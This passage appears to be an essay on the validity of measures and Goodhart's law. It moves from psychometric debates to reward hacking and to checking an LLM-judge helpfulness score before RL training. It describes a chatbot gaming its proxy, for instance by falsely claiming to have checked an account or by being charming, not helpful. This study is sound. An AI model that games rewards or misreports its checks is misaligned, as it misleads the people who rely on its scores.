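Cizek admits a rare exception. In an experiment that the psychologist Robert Guion described in 1980, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. When the line was very close to them, the women, who had shorter arms on average, packed faster, and more of the men failed. The failures showed that the test of packing speed partly measured arm length. Under Messick's rule, the failures also bear on validity, because they came from construct-irrelevant variance. Messick and Cizek therefore agree on at least some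 of the effects that bear on a score's meaning, and part of their dispute is about what to call the rest.

Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, object to merging questions of truth, evidence and ethics. Whether a test measures intelligence is a question of truth, whether there are good grounds to believe it does is a question of evidence, and whether an employer should hire people by their scores is a question of ethics. An IQ test doesn't become a better measure because its use has benefited society. Borsboom (2015), in *Zen and the art of validity theory*, complains that current theories address almost every question about testing except whether a test measures what people want it to.

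Shepard answers that nobody can keep values out of testing, because people have to decide what to call a construct, whom to try the questions on and which differences between groups to remove. History gives her some support, since psychometrics began in the late nineteenth century with a social mission as well as a scientific one (Wijsen, Borsboom and Alexandrova, 2021, *Values in Psychometrics*). But values can explain why a school tests arithmetic and not music without affecting whether the test measures arithmetic. Cizek accepts that values enter at every stage of testing and still treats his two questions as separate.

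*On Consequential Validity* avoids this argument by proposing a broader definition of the test. In one example, a consultant designs a hiring system around tests that predict job performance well. A year later, the hiring decisions turn out worse than the correlations had indicated, perhaps because managers ignored or misread the scores. If the test includes the reports and training that managers receive, its developers are responsible for such mistakes. This assigns responsibility sensibly, but calling the whole system invalid could lead a firm to replace good questions when it only needed a clearer report.

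### Teaching to the test, judged both ways

Suppose a state's mathematics curriculum has ten topics of equal size, but its yearly test always covers the same four. At first nothing depends on the scores, and teachers give every topic equal time. Then the state starts rewarding schools for high scores. School A does not change its teaching, while School B takes time from the six untested topics to drill the four tested ones. The table shows the percentage of the material that pupils know.

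| | School A, before and after | School B, before rewards | School B, after rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tested topics (the test score) | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| Six untested topics | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| All ten topics | 70 | 50 | 44 |

Before the rewards, each school's score matched its pupils' knowledge of the whole curriculum. Afterwards, School B's score rose by 30 points while its pupils' knowledge fell by 6, and the test ranked the two schools in the wrong order.

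On Messick's view, this harm counts against the test's validity. Teachers neglected the six topics because the test left them out, which is construct underrepresentation. The test had always omitted them, but this didn't distort the scores as long as teachers treated all ten topics alike. Since Messick lets validity vary with the circumstances, the scores could be a valid measure of mathematics one year and not the next. The Goodhart effect is then a kind of validity failure that began with the rewards. If the test had covered all ten topics, and School B had found extra time for mathematics by cancelling music, the scores would have been accurate and the loss of music would have been a matter of policy rather than validity.

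Cizek would leave the pupils' lost knowledge out of judgments of validity. But he would have to agree that a score of 80 no longer means that pupils know 80% of the curriculum. Drilling can make an inference false as well as do harm, so excluding consequences doesn't fully separate Goodhart effects from invalidity.

Cizek and Shepard would disagree about validity if the state interpreted the scores correctly. Suppose officials know that a score of 80 reflects only the four tested topics, but keep rewarding schools in the hope of improving mathematics teaching. Cizek could call the scores valid and the policy unjustified. Shepard would call the test invalid for that use, because the testing was meant to improve teaching and the rewards don't do that.

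The causal definition of validity that Borsboom and colleagues propose distinguishes the two failures most clearly. Pupils who know more about the four topics still score higher because they know more, so the test remains a valid measure of those topics after the rewards are introduced. A test can therefore suffer a Goodhart effect and stay valid. The handshake rating was never valid, because being a good clerk never affected anyone's handshake.

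Shepard's emphasis on use makes it harder to distinguish the two failures. If the test is meant for rewarding schools, a critic could say that it was never valid for that use, because rewards were always likely to make teachers neglect the untested topics. By the same reasoning, the typing test would be invalid from the start, since a firm that gives every applicant the same passage can expect them to rehearse it. Every predictable Goodhart effect would then count as initial invalidity.

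This way of speaking is a useful warning to anyone planning rewards, but it leaves out what the measure could do without rewards. The mathematics test ranked the schools correctly when nothing depended on the scores. It might do so again if the state ended the rewards, or if it chose four topics at random each year and kept them secret until the test. Neither change would help a firm that relies on the handshake rating.

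### The idea in AI evaluation

Some writers on AI have adopted consequential validity without taking up the whole dispute. In *Measurement and Fairness*, for example, Jacobs and Wallach treat it as an aspect of construct validity, alongside convergent and discriminant validity, and use it to ask how measurements affect the society in which people use them. This is close to Messick's position, apart from the name.

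Ren and colleagues' objection to "safetywashing" also concerns how a score is used, but Popham's narrow definition of validity is enough to support it. The ETHICS benchmark tests moral knowledge, which is weak evidence of safe behaviour whether or not anyone comes to harm.

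## Does the four-way Goodhart classification assume a proxy that once worked?

Garrabrant's basketball examples all start with a proxy that works, because height and basketball skill are correlated before anyone optimizes either of them. The firm that hires on handshakes uses a proxy that never tracked its goal, so selecting for it gets the firm no more of what it wants. This looks like the kind of failure the four types should explain, but whether any of them does depends on the wording of the classification and on the equation behind its simplest type.

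### The wording

*Goodhart Taxonomy* describes four ways proxies "break when you optimize for them", and uses the word proxy for a measure "observed to correlate" with the goal. Three of the four descriptions also assume this correlation. Causal Goodhart requires "a non-causal correlation", extremal Goodhart involves leaving the "ordinary worlds" where people observed the correlation, and adversarial Goodhart ends with other agents destroying it.

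Manheim and Garrabrant are more explicit, defining a Goodhart effect as "a collapse of the statistical relationship" between goal and proxy, caused by optimization. Their paper begins with a metric that can help people improve a system, but that they then use so heavily that it stops helping. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes the paper as a list of reasons why "a useful measure can become unreliable under optimization".

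Manheim and Garrabrant come close to describing a proxy that was invalid from the start when they discuss a metric and a goal that share an unnoticed cause. The metric correlates with the goal across all cases, but not among cases where the shared cause is the same. For example, short hair predicts height in a group of men and women, but not among women alone. Manheim and Garrabrant compare selection within such a subgroup to extremal Goodhart, because the relationship between metric and goal is different there. The comparison fits a scout who used hair length to find tall people of both sexes and then looked only at women. Manheim and Garrabrant don't discuss a scout who had only ever looked at women, and so never had a working proxy.

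Their paper does contain one metric that starts out uncorrelated with its user's goal, but that user is an adversary. Suppose a regulator keeps the cases with the highest G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is noise. The adversary, who has a different goal, A, knows this and selects for A × X. If X averages zero and is unrelated to A, then A × X has no correlation with A across all cases. Among the cases the regulator keeps, however, X is mostly positive, so a higher A tends to mean a higher A × X, and the regulator's selection has created a correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant don't consider a regulator whose own metric starts out uncorrelated with its goal.

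Regressional Goodhart fits the definition least well, even when the proxy works. Its equation is

M = G + X

where X is normally distributed noise. Among the highest scorers G turns out lower than M suggests, but nothing has to collapse. If G is normal too, each extra point of M brings the same amount of G on average, whether M is 1 or 10. The correlation among the chosen cases does fall, as Manheim points out in the later paper on metric design, but range restriction is enough to explain that.

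One could drop the regressional type for this reason, and count as a Goodhart effect only a failure worse than the proxy's imperfect correlation with the goal would lead one to expect. Or one could keep it by loosening the definition to include any failure to get the most of a goal by optimizing an imperfect but correlated proxy. Both definitions assume a correlated proxy, so neither covers the handshake rating.

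### Noise that has nothing to do with the goal

The regressional equation guarantees a working proxy if the noise is independent of the goal. To see why, take the covariance, which is the correlation before dividing by the two standard deviations:

Cov(M, G) = Cov(G + X, G) = Var(G) + Cov(G, X)

Independence makes the last term zero. That leaves Var(G), the variance of the goal, which is positive whenever the goal varies at all. If G has a standard deviation of 1 and X has a standard deviation of s, dividing by the standard deviations of M and G gives

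r = 1 / √(1 + s²)

This is always above zero. When G and X are normal and average zero, the expected goal at a given proxy value m is

E(G | M = m) = m × Cov(M, G) / Var(M) = m / (1 + s²)

A case z standard deviations above average on M has a score of m = z√(1 + s²), so its expected goal is z / √(1 + s²). This is the same r × z formula that gave the gains from hiring on the typing test. The table shows what happens to cases two standard deviations above average as the noise grows.

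| Standard deviation of the noise | Correlation | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The gain shrinks towards zero but never turns negative. In practice, the correlation of 0.01 in the last row is effectively zero, because a firm would need records on about 40,000 clerks to distinguish it from no correlation.

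### Errors that depend on the goal

Anyone can write any proxy as M = G + X by defining X as M − G, so the equation alone doesn't restrict the proxy. It fits the handshake rating as well as it fits the typing test. The only substantive assumption is that X is independent of G.

Without that assumption, the covariance of M and G is Var(G) + Cov(G, X). It is zero if Cov(G, X) equals −Var(G), and negative if Cov(G, X) is lower still. In both cases, the error tends to fall as the goal rises, by enough to cancel or outweigh the goal's own contribution to the proxy. Here are the firm's three proxies before applicants knew about them, with each proxy and the goal rescaled to a variance of 1.

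| Proxy | Var(X) | Cov(G, X) | Var(G) + Cov(G, X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing test | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Handshake | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Self-assurance | 2.8 | −1.4 | −0.4 |

The typing test's error also correlates negatively with the goal here, but only because of the units. If the firm divides the test scores by 0.6, the new error has no correlation with the goal, and the test fits the regressional model. Dividing by r works for every proxy with a positive correlation. For the handshake rating, the firm would have to divide by zero. For self-assurance, it would have to divide by −0.4, which reverses the rating and makes it a different proxy. So the model covers only proxies that correlate positively with their goal.

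A small enough error rules out the bad cases. The size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so Cov(G, X) can reach −Var(G) only if the error varies at least as much as the goal. The typing test's error has a variance of 0.8, which is too small to cancel the goal. A large error doesn't settle whether a case is bad, because the error may be independent noise.

### Weak and strong Goodhart

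El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the same equation, mostly with independent noise, and ask what happens as selection on M becomes stricter. They call the result weak Goodhart if the correlation between M and the goal among the remaining cases falls to about zero, which makes further optimization useless, and strong Goodhart if that correlation turns negative, which makes further optimization harmful.

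The outcome depends on how often the noise takes extreme values. With a normal goal and normal noise, the correlation among the top cases fades very slowly and the expected goal keeps rising. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the noise follows a power law, so that extreme values are much more common, the expected goal rises at first and then falls back to its value without selection. An extreme score then almost always comes from extreme noise and carries almost no information about the goal. The proxy ends up no better than the handshake rating, although in the plotted example it began with a correlation above 0.9999.

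El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that optimization can make the goal infinitely bad when the noise depends on the goal. But they keep the average noise at zero for every value of the goal, so Cov(G, X) is zero and the initial correlation stays positive. Only the frequency of extreme noise varies with the goal, and it is highest for the worst outcomes. Their simulation of a recommendation system also starts with a good proxy, which underestimates how addictive the content is but has a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. Of 100,000 settings for the system, the one that scored highest on the proxy scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539.

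Their practical advice does not help with poor proxies. They suggest that when noise has frequent extreme values, keeping a smaller share of the cases than √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive, where r is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. This threshold is 14% at a correlation of 0.99, but it exceeds 100% below about 0.71 and is undefined at zero.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. When the goal and the error are both normal, they find that the expected goal above a high threshold m is approximately

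m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, X)) / (Var(G) + Var(X) + 2Cov(G, X))

The numerator is the covariance of M and G, and the denominator is the variance of M. The main text assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the proxy correlates positively with the goal. The appendix omits this condition, so its version of the formula also covers proxies that never worked. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 4.

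| Cov(G, X) | Initial correlation of M and G | Expected goal, as a share of m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −0.35 | −0.25 |

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a negative covariance between goal and error raises the expected goal. That is true under their main condition, but the table shows the opposite when the error varies more than the goal.

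Their definitions of weak and strong Goodhart depend only on the end result of optimization. Goodhart is weak if the expected value of the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if it approaches its minimum. They add a "benign" type, in which the correlation between proxy and goal fades but the goal still reaches its maximum. By these definitions, the third row of the table is weak Goodhart and the fourth is strong, although neither proxy was usefully related to the goal to begin with.

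The same thing can happen in the paper's main example of strong Goodhart, where large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. When the parameter controlling how common extreme errors are is set to 4, the initial covariance of M and G is 1 − 0.3η, where η is the smallest possible error. The proxy's initial correlation with the goal is 0.65 when η = 1 and −0.12 when η = 5. In both cases, the expected goal falls towards zero, its lowest value, under enough selection. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which restates these regimes, introduces them as a way to study when the correlation "breaks", which describes the first proxy but not the second, whose correlation was negative from the start.

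### Is there a fifth type?

One answer is that the classification needs another type. Garrabrant claimed only that there were "(at least) four". The draft of Manheim's later paper on metric design gives this view some support. It lists three situations in which measures fail: the measure isn't aligned well enough with the goal, the system promotes cheating, or people keep using "a formerly useful measure" after conditions have changed. If Manheim thought every failed measure had once been useful, there would be little reason to list the first situation separately from the third.

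The published version adds the h-index as an example, which rates scientists by how often others cite their papers. Manheim thinks people chose this measure largely because citation data were available, and treats that as a problem even apart from manipulation. Self-reported diets also have both problems, since they are inaccurate and easy to falsify.

But a measure that isn't aligned "well enough" may still be a weak proxy, and the draft says its underlying problems "lead to" Goodhart failures. On that reading, choosing a bad measure is a cause of Goodhart effects rather than a type of Goodhart effect. Counting it as a fifth type would also require a definition of Goodhart's law that doesn't involve a collapse.

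Reward hacking, a related idea, has a definition that doesn't require the proxy to correlate with the goal at first. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if increasing it can never decrease the true reward, so a proxy that was always the reverse of the goal counts as hackable. However, the definition is a poor test of validity. If an interviewer gave every applicant the same mark, the rating would be unhackable because nobody could increase it.

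In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses the broader term "proxy failure" for cases where maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes. In one example, people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally, but can measure only happiness. Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Suppose they start with x = 2 and y = 4, for a total value of 6, and increase happiness as far as possible. The total rises to about 6.6, then falls to about 4.2 as beauty reaches zero. If they start with x = 4 and y = 2, the total is again 6, but increasing happiness lowers it from the start.

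Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if increasing it helps at first, and accepts that some proxies make things worse immediately. Using one name for both the delayed and the immediate failure is convenient for someone deciding whether to maximize a proxy at all, but less useful for deciding what to do next. Neth considers stopping when things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy, but acknowledges that this may not improve on the starting point. For people who begin with x = 4 and y = 2, stopping at that point means never using the proxy, because things get worse immediately.

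### An extreme case, or a different subject?

Another answer is that a proxy that never worked is an extreme case of a type already on the list, most obviously the regressional type. *Goodhart Taxonomy* says this type appears whenever proxy and goal "are not exactly the same", which taken literally includes handshakes. Regressional Goodhart also resembles what went wrong with medical spending, where the proxy selected for good access to care as well as for illness, and no relationship collapsed.

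This answer is nearly right for a proxy with no correlation, because the regressional model approaches the handshake rating as the noise grows without limit. It fails for a proxy with a negative correlation, because independent noise can't produce one. The remedy also differs. For purely regressional Goodhart, Garrabrant advises still choosing the option with the highest proxy value, since it remains the best bet. That advice is good for the typing test but pointless for the handshake rating, and with the self-assurance rating it would lead the firm to the worst clerks.

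The handshake rating is less likely to belong to the causal type. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, causal Goodhart goes away if people pick cases where the proxy is already high instead of acting to raise it. If the firm picked applicants whose handshakes had always been firm, still only half of them would be good clerks. The heart drug case is harder to classify, because premature beats did identify patients at risk.

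The remaining answer is that the classification covers only collapses, so leaving out proxies that never tracked the goal doesn't make it incomplete. This answer fits the wording best. It also fits the mathematics, since the regressional model and most of the theory built on it start from a positive correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately draw the same boundary by requiring an initial correlation, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their definition of reward hacking as considering only "reasonable optimization targets".

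Laidlaw and colleagues justify this boundary by arguing that designers choose proxies which "seem to capture the true objective" in familiar situations. An interviewer who rates handshakes also thinks they capture something, but the definition depends on whether they do. So nobody can call a failure reward hacking, or a Goodhart effect, without knowing how the proxy and the goal were related beforehand, and many institutions never had that information.

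The boundary is also less sharp in practice than in theory. If handshake ratings had a correlation of 0.02 with performance, they would count as a case of regressional Goodhart, and Garrabrant's advice to choose the firmest handshake would be correct. But applicants rated two standard deviations above average would, on average, be better clerks by only 0.04 standard deviations, which would hardly justify the cost of the interviews.

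## How can a proxy be checked before anything is optimized against it?

Institutions that never recorded how a proxy related to its goal at the start can seldom find out later, but with a new proxy they can still collect this evidence before optimizing against it. The steps below come mostly from measurement theory, and one invented example illustrates them. A software company wants to train its chatbot to answer customers' questions more helpfully. As a proxy, its engineers have a language model read each question and answer and score the answer's helpfulness from 0 to 100. Before training the chatbot to raise this score, they want to know whether the score tracks helpfulness at all.

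### Step 1: define the goal

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "helpful". The systematized concept is an explicit definition that ties the word to things people can observe. Instruments are the procedures that produce numbers, such as instructions to raters, and measurements are the numbers. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. For example, two popular benchmarks for stereotyping left crowd workers to decide whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype.

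After talking to customers and support staff, the software company defines an answer as helpful to the extent that following it solves the customer's problem without causing a new one. Some customers may object that this leaves out friendliness. They can dispute a plain English sentence much more easily than the instructions and code behind a score, which is one reason Wallach and colleagues want the definition kept separate. If the people involved want incompatible things, Manheim recommends structured discussion to reach an acceptable compromise. He thinks a metric based on incompatible goals is often worse than no metric.

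Jacobs and Wallach add that people should write down the assumptions behind a measure and test them before using it. Britain's Universal Credit system measured claimants' monthly income over one-month periods counted from the date they applied. If someone earning £1,000 a month was paid on 30 March and 29 April, both payments could fall in the same period, so the person would appear to earn £2,000 a month and could lose benefits. The calculation relied on each period containing one payday, an assumption that could have been tested with a calendar.

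### Step 2: choose the cases

Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling (dividing the cases into types and sampling from each). The company plans to check 85 answers, for a reason given in the next step. If 2% of customers' questions are about recovering lost data, a random sample of 85 answers has an 18% chance of including none on that topic. Wrong answers to these questions could do the most harm, so the engineers check some extra ones separately.

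The engineers also compare the score with the definition. Their instructions to the language model mention accuracy and clarity but not new problems that an answer might cause. The score therefore underrepresents the construct before anyone has used it, and the engineers can fix this by adding one sentence to the instructions.

### Step 3: compare the score with a better measure

The engineers choose the 85 answers at random, because selecting high scorers would narrow the range of scores and weaken the correlation (range restriction). A technician who doesn't know the scores then tries each answer on a copy of the customer's set-up and rates from 0 to 10 how well it solved the problem. At half an hour each, this takes about 43 hours. The company trusts these ratings, but producing them takes far too long for them to be used in training.

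To find the number of cases, statisticians convert a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

because the sampling error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the correlation. For r = 0.3, z is about 0.31. The company wants an unrelated score to look related only 5% of the time, which requires a result 1.96 standard errors from zero. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 (80% power), which adds another 0.84. The number of cases is therefore

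n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84)/0.31)² ≈ 85

Suppose the correlation is 0.42. With 85 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.58, so the score is almost certainly related to the technician's ratings. The company should also check whether answers with equal scores are equally good in different languages, such as English and Spanish. Medical spending tracked illness among both Black and White patients but was still misleading for comparing the two groups. This check needs more cases, because splitting 85 answers between several languages leaves few in each.

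### Step 4: look for agreement and disagreement

Campbell and Fiske's comparisons can show what else the score measures. Wallach and colleagues apply them to a score for text that demeans social groups. That score should agree with other measures of demeaning text, and agree less with a measure of merely hostile text. Desai and colleagues' relabeling test on BBQ makes a similar comparison between whole benchmarks.

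The software company has someone rate the friendliness of the 85 answers. Friendliness has a correlation of 0.65 with the helpfulness score and 0.50 with the technician's ratings, perhaps because easy questions tend to get answers that are both cheerful and right. The correlation between the score and the technician's ratings among equally friendly answers is then

(0.42 − 0.65 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.65²)(1 − 0.50²)) ≈ 0.14

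With 85 cases, the engineers can't distinguish 0.14 from zero. The score passed the third step largely because it measures friendliness, so a chatbot trained on it might learn to be charming.

Engineers can find such faults only if they keep individual answers and scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that many problems with benchmarks are invisible in total scores, and that researchers routinely discard the data that would reveal them. Its authors have collected more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 test items. Researchers can use such data to look for questions that fail to separate strong models from weak ones. Similarly, the company can read the answers on which the score and the technician disagree most.

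### Step 5: edit the answers

The engineers next take 40 good answers and make two versions of each. In one, they only add a warm greeting. In the other, they change the name of one menu so that the instructions no longer work. Suppose the greeting raises the score by 9 points on average, and the wrong menu name lowers it by only 2. A valid score would hardly change with the greeting and would fall sharply with the wrong menu name. Both edits are necessary because, as Chen and colleagues found, AI judges can pass the first test and fail the second.

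The engineers give the scoring model the software manual and tell it to check every instruction. They revised the score after studying the first 85 answers, so it may fit those answers by luck, and they repeat the comparisons on a new random sample. The correlation with the technician's ratings falls to 0.30, but friendliness no longer explains it, so the revised score is a better proxy than the original.

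### Step 6: try to cheat

Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people could exploit a metric and changing it before they do. This is related to the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. Manheim warns that teams often do this badly. The company can go beyond discussion by testing its ideas. Its support staff suggest that a chatbot could list ten possible fixes so that one is bound to work, claim to have checked an account that it can't see, or tell everyone to reinstall the software, which cures most faults but deletes the customer's settings. The engineers write 20 such answers and score them. If any of them beats an honest, correct answer, the score has a fault that a random sample of current answers would not have revealed.

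Closing every loophole with a rule can also do damage. If a school measures teachers by their hours in class, the teachers may neglect lesson planning. But if the school also fixes the hours for planning, consultation and everything else, teachers can no longer choose what works best for their pupils.

Manheim also advises people to think about causes. If a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts giving marks for questions, students may ask questions that waste everyone's time. Similarly, a surrogate that predicts deaths may not show what a drug will do, and a correlation among the chatbot's existing answers doesn't show that changing the chatbot to raise the score will help customers.

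Manheim also suggests ways to design the metric. Several metrics can be better than one, because each can cover something the others miss. A school judged only on reading and arithmetic, for example, is not judged on science. But extra metrics add little protection if people can cheat on all of them in the same way. People can also use a metric as a minimum standard instead of something to maximize, though that can backfire too. After regulators limited the hours that flight crews could work, airlines started scheduling crews as close to the limit as possible.

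### Eight recommendations for benchmarks

Bean and colleagues wrote eight recommendations for benchmark creators and tried them out on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Clear definition, but it could measure reading and reasoning separately |
| Measure only that | Slips in arithmetic can lower scores, so the benchmark should do the calculations itself |
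| Choose representative tasks | Varied problems, though reworded versions would help |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All the problems were new |
| Prepare for models having seen the questions | No secret set of problems, and models later did worse on new ones of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Large sample and repeated runs |
| Analyse the errors | Its creators did not |
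| Justify the benchmark's validity | Compared with earlier problem sets, but not linked to logical reasoning in general |

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of school mathematics, although some of the rise in scores over the years probably came from models having seen the problems. A high score is weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general. They don't expect every benchmark to meet every recommendation, but they ask its creators to explain any they skip.

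### What 85 cases can't show

The company's revised score has a correlation of 0.30 with the technician's ratings, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.48. If the true correlation were 0.09, choosing answers that score two standard deviations above average would improve helpfulness by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

A bigger sample would narrow the interval but still consist of ordinary answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns a very high score without helping anyone. A sample of 85 has only an 8% chance of including such an answer. If the chatbot writes 1,000 answers to a question and the company sends the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the trick, and the company will probably send that answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used selection at least this strong.

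A correlation of 0.3 guarantees little under the limit on losses that Laidlaw and colleagues proved. If scores are normally distributed, the limit rules out an average loss when the company picks the better-scoring of two answers, but not when it picks the best-scoring of three. With a correlation of 0.6, it rules out an average loss for up to seven answers. Picking the best-scoring of 20 may still work very well, but the correlation alone can't show that it will.

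### Does accuracy predict the results of training?

Researchers have tested this kind of check on reward models, which they usually evaluate by accuracy, meaning how often a model prefers the better answer in a fixed set of examples. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' accuracy with their performance in two uses. In the first, 113 reward models each picked the answer they rated best out of 16 for questions from seven other tests. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers picked.

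In the second, they used 17 reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Accuracy helped identify the worst reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Some of the most accurate gave poor results because they were built from a different base model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

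Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a weaker relationship. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for the truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when the accuracy measure ignored errors unlikely to do harm.

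They also showed that some proxy errors help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When the best answer was rare at the start, training on the true rewards made the model settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the proxy wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the model moved directly to the best one. A less accurate proxy can therefore be better to train on, depending on which answers the model gives at the start.

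*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that explain their choices in writing, and used each to train the same language model, Qwen3-8B.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with a faulty reason (HelpSteer3) | 40.0% | 59.0% |
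| Language model after training | Improved | Got much worse |

Lai and colleagues counted a model's choice of reply as correct only if its reason was also sound. For example, a model would get no credit for choosing a sympathetic reply to an upset person because it used bullet points. By this measure, Qwen3-14B scored 44.5% on HelpSteer3 and RRM-32B only 30.6%. Lai and colleagues report that this stricter measure predicts the results of training better than accuracy does, which supports checking why a proxy gives the scores it does. However, Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. It also scored highest by this measure on two of the three tests, so the measure may partly reflect agreement with Gemini.

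Accuracy predicts training success much better in some other settings. *PRIME* (2026) tested models that check solutions to mathematics and engineering problems. Their accuracy explained 94% of the variation in the performance of 8-billion-parameter models trained with them, and 92% for 14-billion-parameter models. *RoboReward* (2026) also found a strong positive correlation between reward accuracy and training success in simulated robot tasks. Solutions to these problems are usually right or wrong, so a reward model is less likely to pick the better answer for a bad reason.

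The choice of test cases also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that, during training, a reward model scores only answers from the model being trained, so its accuracy on other models' answers may be misleading. The software company avoided this problem, at least for the start of training, by sampling its own chatbot's answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with later results than other benchmarks do. These results make it hard to give a single figure for how well accuracy predicts the results of training.

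### Optimizing a little first

A different view is that people learn more about a proxy by optimizing it gently and watching the results than by checking it beforehand. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) says the ultimate test of a reward model is whether it produces a good language model. Among the best reward models in the study, higher scores on an older benchmark went with worse results after training. Since full training is very expensive, the researchers also used a cheaper test, in which a reward model picks the best of up to 32 answers whose correctness can be verified. If its picks become more accurate and then less accurate as the number of answers grows, the reward model has started to favour bad answers.

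The software company could run a similar pilot. For each of 85 questions, the chatbot writes 16 answers, and a technician compares the highest-scoring answer with one chosen at random, without knowing which is which. If the score has a correlation of 0.3 with helpfulness among answers to the same question, and the relationship stays linear at the top of the range, the highest-scoring answer should be about 0.5 standard deviations more helpful than average and win about 65% of the comparisons. Eighty-five comparisons are enough to detect that advantage with 80% power.

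The pilot takes the technician twice as long as the third step, since there are two answers to try for each question. But it tests high-scoring answers, the kind training will produce. It also compares answers to the same question, so easy questions can't make the score look better than it is.

Evidence from reward models supports much of this argument. Lai and colleagues tested one of their language models regularly during training, which is how they discovered that it was getting worse while its reward was still rising. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models reached their best true score at about the same distance from their starting point as smaller ones, so a pilot on a small model may show roughly when to stop training a large one.

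But a pilot doesn't replace the earlier steps. The company can tell whether the winning answers are better only because it has defined helpfulness and has a technician to test them. Early success also doesn't guarantee later success. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold scores rose and then fell.

Monitoring can miss a problem even when the company has a good measure of success. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained with rewards based on images, describes cases where robots succeeded at their task more often while one kind of failure also became more common. If the company watched only the technician's average rating, it might not notice that more customers were losing their settings, so it should count the faults from the sixth step separately.

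### When checking is difficult or too expensive

Wallach and colleagues note that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally agreed scores to compare a measure with. The company's technician can see whether a lost file has come back, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a chatbot's advice about a divorce was wise. Researchers then have to rely on definitions, related measures and edited answers, which can expose a bad proxy but give weaker evidence that a proxy is good. Pilots may also be impossible. Manheim mentions a proposal for companies to share their profits if they earn a vast windfall by inventing general AI first. The proposal needs a measure of when the windfall has arrived, and nobody can test that measure before the event, which may happen only once.

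Evidence that a measure works also applies only to the kinds of cases already checked. Wallach and colleagues want people to recheck a measure's validity whenever they use it in a new context. If the software company starts selling to hospitals, its 85 answers to small businesses will show little about whether the score works for hospitals' questions. Manheim recommends regular reviews, because even a good metric can fail as behaviour changes.

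The two samples and the pilot would take the company's technician about 170 hours. Some critics told Wallach and colleagues that they had no time or budget for such work, or that current evaluations "kind of work". Wallach and colleagues reply that rough evaluations are no longer enough as AI systems are used in more real situations, and that people who already think about their assumptions will find the extra work fairly light. They admit that nobody knows definitively how much validity is enough, but they want stronger evidence when the stakes are high. Manheim agrees that the effort should depend on how important the metric is and how likely it is to be manipulated. When little is at stake, he accepts that ease of measurement may matter most, if people choose an easy measure deliberately.
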